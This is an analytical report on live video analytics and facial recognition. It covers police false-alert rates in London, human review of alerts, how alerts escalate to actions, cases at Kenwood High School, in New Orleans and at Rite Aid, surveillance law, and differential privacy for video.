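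The software now makes far fewer mistakes. The Metropolitan Police's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists 248 deployments from January to 7 September 2026, which together involved about 4.07 million faces, 2,435 alerts and 13 confirmed false alerts. The log's "false alert rate" is again the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces.

The table adds one deployment from the same log and a British Transport Police trial described in Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

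| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | Confirmed false | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 1 January to 7 September 2026 | about 4.07 million | 2,435 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Cricklewood only, 3 August 2026 | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 0.03% | 17% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | more than 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

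The transport police had the best result per face in the table, although their only alert in six months and 18 deployments was wrong. A system that never gave an alert would score even better on this measure. The Metropolitan Police's rate is also low per alert, so its per-face rate does not hide a bad result. One deployment with six alerts is far too small a sample to show that Cricklewood had a particular problem.

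The watchlist held about 18,000 people, so checking those four million faces took about 73 billion comparisons, with one confirmed false alert for every 5.6 billion. All these rates are based on the same 13 false alerts.

The count of 13 false alerts depends on what officers could confirm. The log lists nearly 40 alerts as true but unconfirmed and none as false but unconfirmed. If all the unconfirmed alerts were wrong, the false share would rise from 0.5 to about 2 per cent, still much lower than in 2019. The log also has small inconsistencies. For example, three alerts at King's Cross led to three arrests but are missing from the column for true alerts. It also doesn't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

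The 2026 log records 1,266 arrests, 267 other outcomes and 885 cases without action, which leaves 17 alerts unaccounted for. Some of the 885 people may have had to stop and answer questions, but the log has no column for stops. An alert can correctly identify somebody and still lead to no action. Big Brother Watch said that most of the people flagged in the force's previous annual figures were not wanted for arrest. In the 2026 log, 52 per cent of alerts led to an arrest.

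The police reported ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, out of more than three million faces. According to *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025), officers did not stop four of the people concerned and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Officers may have recognised the mistake in those four cases or may not have reached the person, so looking at the pictures caught at most four of the ten false alerts. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the figure is consistent with the experiments in which people overlooked rare mismatches.

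Officers in London get little practice at spotting mistakes. At the 2026 rate, one alert in 187 is false, or one every 19 deployments. An officer who works at only some deployments could go months without seeing one. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the data-protection regulator also found that the force does not refresh its training for live facial recognition.

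Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's view that the sample is very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends partly on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be about 5 per cent. If a quarter were, it would be about 1 in 2,400. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because a false alert can occur only if the passer-by resembles someone on it. The force may be right, but ten alerts are not enough to tell without figures for both the passers-by and the watchlist.

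### Should the screen show what caused the alert?

RATP wanted the software in the French trial to mark the object or person that triggered an alert, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the scene without that cue. The Comité d'évaluation treats the lack of marking as one of the features that affected performance.

RATP's view makes most sense for abandoned objects, where station furniture caused more than half of SNCF's wrong alerts during the Olympics. If the screen had shown a box around a bench, the reviewer could have dismissed the alert at once. Without the box, the reviewer has to search the hall for something the software might have misclassified as a bag. If a real suitcase that the software has not reported is also in view, the reviewer could treat a false alert as correct.

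SNCF's worry has experimental support. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, recorded people's eye movements as they searched noisy images for a target. For some of them, a simulated aid marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the other objects. In the experiment where the marks showed possible locations, people with the aid did better overall, but they missed more of the unmarked targets than people without it and looked at a smaller part of the image.

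On a railway, this could mean that the reviewer sees a box around one trespasser, confirms the alert and never looks for the second person behind a signal cabinet. The unmarked picture gives the reviewer more reason to look around, but doing so takes time. With at most 44 seconds per alert on average, as in Cannes, the reviewer may not search properly anyway.

Reviewers can be influenced by the software under either arrangement. SNCF's reviewers saw no box, but they already knew what the software had reported, such as an intrusion. Based on Howard and colleagues' results, the words "abandoned object" alone could lead a reviewer to accept weaker evidence, although their experiment used faces rather than station scenes.

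For checking alerts, a plain box around an object seems more useful than a box labelled "abandoned bag, 94 per cent". Both show the reviewer which object to examine, but the label also suggests the answer. The software could also show the unmarked live picture first and add the box after the reviewer has given an initial answer, or when the reviewer asks for it.

Some evidence supports having people make their own judgment before they see the computer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting a computer's advice on changing the ingredients of a meal. One design had them answer before seeing the advice. In a study of 199 participants, these designs together led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. The designs that helped people most were also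 the ones they liked least. A control-room version would need its own test, because an extra five seconds matters more when someone is on the track than when someone is planning a meal.

So RATP is probably right about location, at least for objects, and SNCF is right that a mark can narrow the search. The trial could have tested this directly by showing reviewers the same clips with and without boxes. The clips would have needed to include events the software had missed, because that is where the harm from marking would appear.

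### When a second look adds something

Reviewers are best at catching software mistakes that people would not make themselves. A person can see straight away that a puddle is not a suitcase, or that the "object" on the floor is somebody asleep. Review helps much less when the person is likely to make the same mistake as the software, as with two faces that look alike or a stranger in the same coat as a bag's owner.

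A deployer can say that a person checks every alert even if that person sees too little to reject most of the false ones. In an invented example, two reviewers each receive 100 alerts, 20 of them correct, and both forward 19 of the correct ones. The first can check a neighbouring camera and rejects 90 per cent of the 80 false alerts, so she forwards 8 false ones, and 70 per cent of what she forwards is correct. The second sees only the still image and the software's label and rejects 20 per cent of the false alerts, so he forwards 64 false ones, and only 23 per cent of what he forwards is correct.

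The first reviewer does better because she has information the software did not use. For a bag, that might be another camera or the last minute of video, which could show the owner walking to a ticket machine. For someone on the track, it might be the list of authorised workers. For a face, a tattoo, the person's height or an identity document can help a lot, but a second look at the same two photographs adds little unless the officer is unusually good at comparing faces.

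A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the software's verdict gives a separate opinion, even if it is based on the same picture, whereas one who sees the verdict first may mostly repeat it. A low approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are judging independently. RATP's reviewers forwarded very few alerts, but they were deciding whether anyone needed to act rather than whether the software was right.

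The most reliable check in the London trials was talking to the person in the street. These conversations showed that 14 of the 22 people stopped were not on the watchlist, although officers at the screen had accepted the matches. In a later pilot in Croydon, where staff watched the camera feeds remotely, one false alert also led to a stop, and officers on the spot quickly recognised the mistake and let the person go. The check was independent because the conversation gave officers new information, but it required stopping innocent people.

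## How alerts lead to actions, and who can stop them

Once a reviewer accepts an alert, or a system skips the review, an action follows. It can be as minor as a coloured line on a control-room screen or as serious as police officers with drawn guns confronting the people on camera. The harder an action is to undo, the more important it is that somebody can cancel it in time.

### From a message on a screen to an armed response

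The table puts seven common actions roughly in order of how hard they are to undo. Installations differ, so the entries describe typical arrangements.

| Action | Usual trigger | Time left to intervene | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display on a screen | Any event above the threshold | No limit, because nothing else happens | The operator |
| Notification to a phone | An event, or a reviewer's approval | Until a recipient acts on it | The sender, if the correction reaches every recipient |
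| Loudspeaker warning | An intrusion or loitering event | None if it is automatic, unless the deployer builds in a delay | An operator can cut it short |
| Door or gate control | An intrusion or a watchlist match | None before an automatic lock closes, then seconds to reopen it | The control room, or the person inside if there is an emergency release |
| Drone or guard dispatch | A reviewer's call, or an automatic rule | The travel time | The dispatcher, the pilot or the guard |
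| Fine or ban | A decision by an official or a shop employee | Days for a fine sent by post, almost none for a ban announced at the door | The office or shop that issued it, or a court |
| Armed police response | A call to the police | The travel time, often a few minutes | The dispatcher, then the officers on the spot |

The order depends on circumstances. A door that wrongly stays locked for ten seconds is usually a small nuisance, but it can be dangerous during a fire.

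Sending a patrol car gives a reviewer more time to stop the response than triggering a loudspeaker does. Dallas Observer's *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* reports that police told the city council new cameras can detect wrong-way driving or street takeovers, so that officers can respond before anyone dials 911. While the patrol car is on its way, someone can check the live video and call the car back.

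A drone can turn back too, but it keeps the footage it has already filmed. In August 2026 the New Orleans city council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drone operations, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The usefulness of these reports will depend on the flight records, and Bruce Reilly, deputy director of the campaign group Voice of the Experienced, claims in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) that police log barely any information about nearly all their flights.

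A public accusation may be the hardest action to reverse, short of violence. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a man who has worked with a New Orleans youth charity for 16 years says he was linked to a crime he did not commit. He blames facial recognition and inaccurate information that a casino gave the police. He has hired a lawyer and wants an apology. This is only his account, but it shows why withdrawing an accusation may not repair the damage, since people who heard it may never hear that it was wrong.

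### When it makes sense to act without a check

Suppose that acting on a correct alert brings a benefit B, compared with doing nothing, and that acting on a wrong one costs C. If p is the probability that the alert is right, acting at once beats ignoring the alert only when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

The next table shows how large B has to be for alerts of different quality. It uses figures from the French trial and from the invented 300-camera system, where false alerts far outnumbered the few real events.

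| Alerts | Share that are right | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| RATP during the Olympics, counting only those that reviewers forwarded | 0.7% | 148 × C |
| Invented system | 1.7% | 58 × C |
| Invented system with a second model checking | 23.8% | 3.2 × C |
| RATP intrusion alerts during the Olympics | 79% | 0.27 × C |

The two RATP rows differ so much partly because p must be the probability that the action is right, not just that the detection is right. Ordering an authorised worker off the track by loudspeaker is a mistake even when the alert is correct.

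The rule also compares acting with doing nothing, when a deployer can usually have someone look first. Checking costs time. Call D the part of the benefit that disappears while the reviewer looks. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, acting at once is better only when

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + D)

So at 1.7 per cent precision, the delay alone has to do 58 times as much harm as a wrong action. This is a much stricter test, because D is often only a small part of B.

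The invented system gives 4.5 correct alerts and about 259 false ones a day. If a wrong loudspeaker warning loses 1 point for startling a passenger and a correct one gains 100, automatic warnings gain 450 points a day and lose 259, a net gain of 191. If a reviewer takes 30 seconds to check each alert and the delay loses a fifth of the benefit, the correct warnings still gain 360 points and there are no wrong ones, so checking is much better. If a train is close and the delay loses four-fifths of the benefit, checking gains only 90 points, and the automatic warning is better.

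Reviewers make mistakes, as the experiments on rare targets and similar faces showed, which weakens the case for checking. If a reviewer stops only half the false alerts, skipping the check is worthwhile once the loss from delay reaches 29 times C, instead of 58. The reviewer's wages weaken the case further. However, B may shrink without checking, because people who hear 259 false warnings a day will probably stop listening.

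Nobody can put reliable numbers on B and C for an armed response. Someone could reasonably argue that stopping a school shooting is worth hundreds of times the harm of a mistaken police visit, and the first formula might then justify sending officers to every gun alert. The second formula would justify this only if taking a minute or two to check the alert did that much harm. It would also have to include the burden on the police, who could not attend a real emergency while responding to false alerts.

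The formulas don't specify whose losses to count. A shop that ejects the wrong person loses one sale, while that person may have to go without a prescription and be humiliated in front of a child. A deployer that counts only its own losses will act on weaker evidence than the people on camera would accept.

### Software that chooses the action

In simple systems, a fixed rule ties each event to one action. Some newer products leave the choice to another program. Intel's live video alert program, according to its 2026 documentation, passes each alert to a separate service, where an AI agent or a set of rules picks from a list of tools. The service can write the alert to a log, save a picture, call a webhook (a web address where another program receives messages) or publish a message over MQTT, a protocol common among sensors and building equipment.

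A webhook or an MQTT message only passes the alert on, and the receiving equipment determines what happens next, so a tool that looks harmless can be dangerous. If a deployer has connected the webhook to a door controller, the agent locks the door when it picks "webhook". Finding out which actions the agent can take therefore requires tracing each message to the equipment that acts on it.

Each camera has its own waiting time between repeated actions, so three cameras that film one trespasser could start three actions. The program can also take a stronger action after several detections in a row. It will therefore take the stronger action if the model keeps mistaking a bench for a bag, but probably won't if a knife is visible for only a second.

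Intel's list of features doesn't include a step where a person approves the agent's actions. A deployer could add one by letting the agent log alerts and save pictures on its own but requiring a reviewer to approve any other action.

NVIDIA's *How to Build an Autonomous Video Analytics Agent for Live Camera Feeds* (2026) promotes agents that carry out actions "without constant human oversight". Before an agent acts, a second model checks the alerts and filters out false ones. NVIDIA says this ensures high accuracy but gives no figure. In the invented system, a second model made automatic announcements much easier to justify, but about three in four alerts were still wrong, which would be far too many if the system called the police for each one.

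Vendors also sell software as a replacement for the operator's judgement. In the trade-magazine article *The Machine That Watches Everything*, Rothman (2026) introduces Ambient.ai's product as a platform that thinks like a security operator. This description shows what is on offer to buyers, but it is not evidence of how often the product is right.

### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

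On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating crisps with friends outside the school after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches camera images for guns. It reported that he might have one. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

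- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer. Because it is after school hours, he or she calls the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

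Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty crisp packet. In an interview quoted by ABC17 News, he said he had wondered whether he was about to die.

The review worked, taking at most two minutes and ending 17 minutes before officers arrived. The mistake came from a second route to the police. Omnilert had sent the alert to the reviewers and, at the same time, to other people "for awareness purposes", as the school system puts it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police.

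The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation also came by text message, which the inspector general says is easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

So the cancellation closed the official route but did not stop the principal from phoning, and nobody between the principal and the patrol car had to check whether the alert was still active. The description "a suspicious person with a weapon" also left out that software had raised the alarm and that three people had rejected it. At least some officers seem to have learned that the alarm came from software, since WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes them doubting it, but by then they had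 already responded. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. Better training would help, but each recipient would still have to remember the rule under stress. Sending alerts to principals only after a reviewer has validated them would have prevented this case, but principals would hear about a real gun a minute or two later, and staff may need that time to move students. Alternatively, the screen with the picture could show "under review" or "cancelled", even when the user zooms in. The precinct could also phone the safety office while officers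 are driving, and at Kenwood it had about six minutes to do so.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The reviewers spare students the unnecessary police responses that would follow if every alert went straight to the police. The reviewers also need to be able to send a cancellation to everyone who has seen an alert.

It is less clear what the software reacted to. The company blamed the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image, while the inspector general concluded that the position and movement of Allen's hand caused the alert. The inspector general found no racial bias because the software doesn't consider race or gender, but that doesn't prove it makes mistakes equally often for every group. Proving that would require comparing its false alerts across groups. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, also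 asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It still had the system then, under a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the original training because there were no attendance logs.

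### Face matches on officers' phones in New Orleans

At Kenwood, a human check came before the official call to the police, but in New Orleans, matches could go to officers without one. Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs a network of more than 5,000 cameras on private property. About 200 of them use facial recognition to compare passers-by with a list of around 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR report. Some people on the list are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime.

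Project NOLA's software automatically sent officers the name and current location of a possible match through a mobile app, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. On busy days there are hundreds of matches. The ACLU, which campaigns against the system, says that Project NOLA had no contract with the police and that individual officers dealt with it outside official channels, using their personal phones.

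A 2022 city ordinance already required human involvement. It limited police to searching for specific suspects in violent crime investigations, and officers had to request each search, as StateScoop reports, citing the Washington Post. With live alerts, the camera finds a face before the officer hears about it, so nobody has to explain beforehand why the police need to find that person. The process failed here, and the lack of prior justification would have been a problem even if every match had been correct.

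Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post published its investigation, but she still considers them valuable. In Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, she asks the council for access to immediate alerts, citing the attack on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025 and the escape of ten prisoners that May. In the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, Lagarde argues that lost time can mean lost lives. According to *Face Value*, his system identified two of the escaped prisoners within minutes of the alert about the escape, and police soon caught both.

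The escape is good evidence that a fast face search can help, but it is weaker evidence for sending matches straight to officers, because it happened on 16 May, after Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts. Police were also looking for ten known people, and a request can cover that sort of search for specific suspects. The crime commission credits camera footage with helping police track the Bourbon Street attacker and confirm that he had acted alone, but does not mention a face alert.

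Kirkpatrick could stop her officers from receiving alerts, but she could not switch off the system. Lagarde controls the list and the software, and the building owners can unplug the cameras. Lagarde said that, as of December 2025, Project NOLA still searched for federal and state agencies and sent the New Orleans police "unsolicited" tips when a camera found someone they were looking for. If his staff check each match before sending a tip, the pause has added a reviewer. But that reviewer works for the non-profit, and the police department has no direct authority over how carefully the reviewer checks.

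The council did not settle the matter. According to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025), proposed ordinance 35,137 would have authorised continued use of the live system, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025. His spokesperson told Axios that it needed further study (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The more recent accounts come from opponents. Vogel writes in a January 2026 interview, *Battle Over Facial Recognition in New Orleans Will Shape Future of Surveillance*, that the council and police were still pushing for the technology. In September 2026, Reilly complained that nobody had been held accountable for breaking the city's rules.

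### Rite Aid's standing instructions

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, required a person to judge each match. Its cameras compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, and employees received alerts on their phones. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) accused the company in a court complaint of failing to take reasonable steps to protect shoppers from mistakes. The details below are the agency's allegations, which Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied.

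Each watchlist entry had an instruction based on why the person was on the list. "Observe and Provide Customer Service" was the mildest. Most entries had "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. With "911 Alert", employees were supposed to tell the police that a potentially violent or dangerous person had entered the store. The company had chosen the action before the camera recorded anyone, and the employee only had to decide whether the two faces matched.

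Employees had little information for judging whether a match was correct. Alerts generally did not include the confidence score, so a match just above the threshold looked the same as a near-certain one. Training was meant to last an hour or two, but never covered how to compare faces. The company told employees to call out the listed person's name before asking them to leave, yet most entries had only a partial name or no name. In one case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because of a match with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

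Employees did not reliably follow the instructions. When the instruction was to observe or provide customer service, they recorded asking the shopper to leave more often than they recorded observing. A graded list of responses protects people only if someone checks that employees follow it.

The most serious fault was that mistakes did not lead to corrections. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, including a "Bad Match", but did not do so for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. One picture from a store in the Bronx caused more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of these alerts. All the recorded outcomes were "Bad Match", but the picture's entry stayed active.

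That picture accounted for nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in the period, which implies a little over 20,000 alerts, or perhaps one to three a day in each store that used the system. Store employees did not face a constant stream of alerts as the officers in Cannes did, but they had other work to do. Any employee could dismiss a bad match, but the picture would keep triggering alerts at other stores until somebody removed or replaced it. A manager who looked at the alerts for each entry could have spotted the problem quickly, since a shoplifter from the Bronx was unlikely to be in Los Angeles hundreds of times.

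Rite Aid also seems not to have considered the harm to shoppers. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". It did not mention wrongly accusing people or keeping them from their medicines.

A federal court entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued its own order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years, which should run until about March 2029. It also gave the company 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system and any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban now has little practical effect.

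## What these systems reveal about people, and which uses the law allows

Live analytics searches everyone in view. Rite Aid's software had to check every shopper's face against a watchlist, although most matched nobody on it. Ordinary recording affects those shoppers less, because staff usually delete the footage without watching it. In London's 2026 deployments, more than 99.9 per cent of the faces that police compared with their watchlists produced no alert.

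### From one sighting to a route

A year of sightings of a car can show where its driver works, whom she visits at night and how often she goes to a hospital, though a single sighting reveals little. RIPOST, a French security law of August 2026, extends storage of number-plate data to one year, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The civil-liberties group adds that officials will be able to look up past movements outside a judicial investigation, and that the intelligence services may analyse them with algorithms.

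If Oakland's cameras read the average vehicle about 36 times in 30 days, a year of stored reads would include about 440 sightings of it.

Removing names from a record of a long route does little to protect the person who took it. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Routes recorded by cameras have more gaps than phone records, but somebody who knows where a colleague was on four occasions could probably still find her in a large set of unnamed routes.

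Passers-by cannot see when a camera gains a new function, because it looks the same. In a court brief against the city of Marseille, La Quadrature du Net (2023) cites a magazine report from December 2019 about software for some fifty existing street cameras. The software would let officials spot abandoned objects, identify brawls automatically and follow a demonstration, partly by picking up sound. CNIL told the magazine it had never heard of the project.

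In Nice, opponents alleged before the Tribunal administratif that software from BriefCam or Wintics on the city's cameras made facial recognition possible. To check this, a resident would have to see the software's licence and settings, because the cameras would look the same either way.

### Changed behaviour and unequal errors

There is some evidence that people avoid places where the police use facial recognition, though most of it concerns what people say they would do. The London Policing Ethics Panel (2019) surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners. Most found police use of live facial recognition acceptable. However, 38 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used it, though some of them would surely go anyway.

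Trying to avoid the cameras can also attract attention. During a police test in Romford in 2019, a man covered his face as he walked past the cameras. Officers stopped him, photographed him and, after an argument, fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but it shows why people may not be free to opt out of the comparison.

The evidence on unequal error is stronger. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms for the American standards institute NIST. For many of them, the false-match rate differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. If a group makes up a tenth of passers-by and its false-match rate is ten times everyone else's, about 53 per cent of false alerts will flag its members.

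The gap in error rates between ethnic groups depends heavily on the product and its threshold. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the force's usual threshold, but it did find one at lower thresholds. In December 2025 the laboratory published a test of different software, which British police use to search stored pictures. At one setting, false-positive rates were 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people.

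Software that ignores faces can also treat people unequally, as when the French trial's software mistook homeless people for abandoned objects. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale argues that poorly audited video software could lead to people in comparable situations being treated differently without any legal basis. This is a sound reason to measure error rates by group, though the argument includes no measurements.

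### How a temporary use spreads

The legal basis for the French trial was due to end in March 2025, and Parliament first tried to extend it through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even indirect, to the original bill (cited in La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The Council objected to how Parliament had passed the measure, so Parliament could try again.

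A later law extended the trial to 2027 in connection with the 2030 Winter Olympics, and RIPOST has now extended it to the end of 2030. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps. It points out that the authorities have already found a sufficient risk of terrorism or serious harm at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches.

Lack of time is another, more ordinary explanation. In a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, a deputy discussing preparations for the 2030 Games said that time had run short before the 2024 Games, and gave algorithmic video as the first example. Deployers did need weeks of calibration, so they have a reason to ask for a longer trial. But the same reasoning can justify an extension before every large event, and Parliament did not narrow the list of places despite the poor results of 2024.

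Legal permission for video analytics does not expand automatically, even where cameras are already allowed. Since 1995, French law has allowed cameras in shops at particular risk of assault or theft, according to a committee report of the Assemblée nationale. The Assemblée adopted a provisional text that would have let software analyse those images for signs of theft, with notice to the public. According to La Quadrature du Net, the deputy behind that bill tried to add its contents to RIPOST, but the joint committee of both chambers rejected his amendment. The group says shops still use such software on a large scale.

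### The public-safety case

The best argument for live analytics is that it can detect rare, serious events that nobody is watching for. The clearest French case is the person who crawled under a locomotive at the Gare du Nord. The software didn't need to identify the person or store anything after the operator had dealt with the alert.

Research on ordinary cameras gives this argument some support. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) combined 40 years of studies and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 per cent compared with control areas, but had no significant effect on violent crime. The overall reduction was larger where staff actively monitored the cameras. If analytics make it possible to monitor more cameras actively, they could spread some of that benefit, but an alert may not work as well as an operator who is already watching.

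Human monitoring isn't neutral either. For *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999), Norris and Armstrong spent nearly 600 hours in three British control rooms. Operators singled out Black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as expected from their share of the population, and about a third of the people they followed had given no obvious reason to be followed. A rule that reports anyone who steps onto a track could be fairer than an operator who chooses whom to follow, provided that it detects everyone equally well and its zones aren't limited to certain neighbourhoods.

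The case for facial recognition rests more on finding people the police already want. The Metropolitan Police's live deployments in 2026 led to about one arrest for every 3,200 faces scanned. Some of the people arrested might otherwise have avoided arrest for months, but the log doesn't show how many the police would soon have found by visiting their homes. The case is strongest for a small list of people suspected of serious violence and gets weaker as the list grows to include minor offences.

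French ministers have made the safety case for RIPOST mainly by pointing to exposed places. According to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026), the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, named the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's Saint-Charles station as possible sites. He described the software as a way to detect "abnormal situations" and help security staff respond. The French results support his case reasonably well for detecting people on the tracks, but much less for detecting unattended luggage, one of the main worries at an airport.

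### Blurring, body outlines and deletion

Suppliers often offer technical protections as a way to keep the safety benefits without the loss of privacy. How much these protections help depends on whom they are meant to protect people from.

Processing video in the camera protects against interception and break-ins at a central server, because the images need not leave the device, but it doesn't reduce the number of people analysed. An operator who controls the camera can also change what it detects by updating the software, so this protection works best if an outsider can check which software is running.

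Blurring hides a person's identity only if the software finds everything that could identify them in every frame. Suppose it finds a face in 99 per cent of frames, and the person is in view for 20 seconds at 10 frames a second. If the errors are independent, the chance that the face is blurred in all 200 frames is 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰). In practice, errors cluster, so some people stay hidden throughout and others appear clearly for several frames.

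Even a perfect blur may not hide a person's identity. *Privid* (2021), a paper on privacy for video queries, gives the example of a viewer who knows that a particular person carries a certain bag or rides an unusual bicycle, and so could still recognise them. Weak blurring also leaves patterns that software can learn. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained ordinary neural networks to recognise people in pixelated and blurred images.

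Replacing people with grey body outlines removes more detail but still shows when someone has fallen or entered a forbidden zone, so it could suit a care home or a platform edge. The outline can still reveal how a person walks, and anyone the software fails to detect stays fully visible. Obscuring images also makes some harmless uses impossible. As *Privid* points out, a planner who wants to know how many people walk past camera A and then camera B has to match individuals first, although the final total may be safe to publish.

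Short retention periods limit later searches. If a police force deletes a face template as soon as it finds no match, as the Metropolitan Police says it does, nobody can later use that template to reconstruct where the person went. But deletion happens only after the analysis, and the deployer may keep alerts or route records longer than the video they came from, so the video's deletion period doesn't fully describe what the deployer keeps.

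### Differential privacy for video

*Privid* describes a system that limits how much any short appearance can change the answer to a question about the whole video, instead of trying to find and hide each person. The system builds on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result.

The video owner chooses a length of time in seconds, ρ (rho), and a number of appearances, K. An event is (ρ, K)-bounded if at most K stretches of video, each no longer than ρ seconds, contain all of it. In the paper's example, a person is in view for 30 seconds before entering a building and for 10 seconds on the way out, so the tightest bound on the visit is ρ = 30 seconds and K = 2.

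Two videos v and v′ are neighbours if the frames in which they differ are (ρ, K)-bounded. One might show the visit, while the other is the same except that the person never came. A system M gives (ρ, K, ε)-event-duration privacy if this holds for all neighbouring videos, any finite set of queries and every set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(v) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(v′) ∈ S]

Here M(v) is the system's answers to all the queries together, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, no set of answers can be more than 1.11 times as likely with the visit as without it, or the other way round. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.72.

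To achieve this, the system cuts the video into short pieces and runs the analyst's program on each piece separately. It then adds up the results and adds random noise before releasing the total. The required noise depends on how many rows of results one visit could affect:

largest number of affected rows = rows per piece × K × (1 + ρ ÷ length of a piece, rounded up)

For 5-second pieces with up to 10 rows each, the visit above gives 10 × 2 × 7 = 140 rows. For a simple count with ε = 1, the noise would average about 140 in either direction. Noise of that size hardly matters in a monthly total of 100,000 people, but it makes an hourly total of 200 useless.

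The owner has to know roughly how long people stay in view, but doesn't have to detect every person. In a busy street scene, the detector missed 76 per cent of the people and vehicles, but tracking still put the longest appearance at 354 seconds, above the true 270. The estimates for a campus and a motorway were also above the true values. These are only three ten-minute clips, and an estimate that is too short would weaken the protection for the people who stay longest.

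The paper reports 79 to 99 per cent of the accuracy of a system without privacy protection. Protection gets weaker when somebody returns often. A person who makes the same two appearances every day appears 14 times in a week, and the guarantee that hides whether she came at all that week weakens to 7ε. If ε is 1, the limit rises from 2.72 to nearly 1,100, which is so high that it gives little protection. Whether she came on a particular day still has the original protection.

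The guarantee covers what analysts learn from the answers. *Privid* assumes that the owner of the video is honest and keeps full control of it. A city could use the method to give a shopping association visitor numbers without handing over the footage, but the method would not protect residents from the city itself.

### Why it cannot protect the person in an alert

*Privid* excludes searches for a stolen car or a missing child because they require the system to identify an individual. The same conflict arises even when an alert contains no name, for the reason the formula shows.

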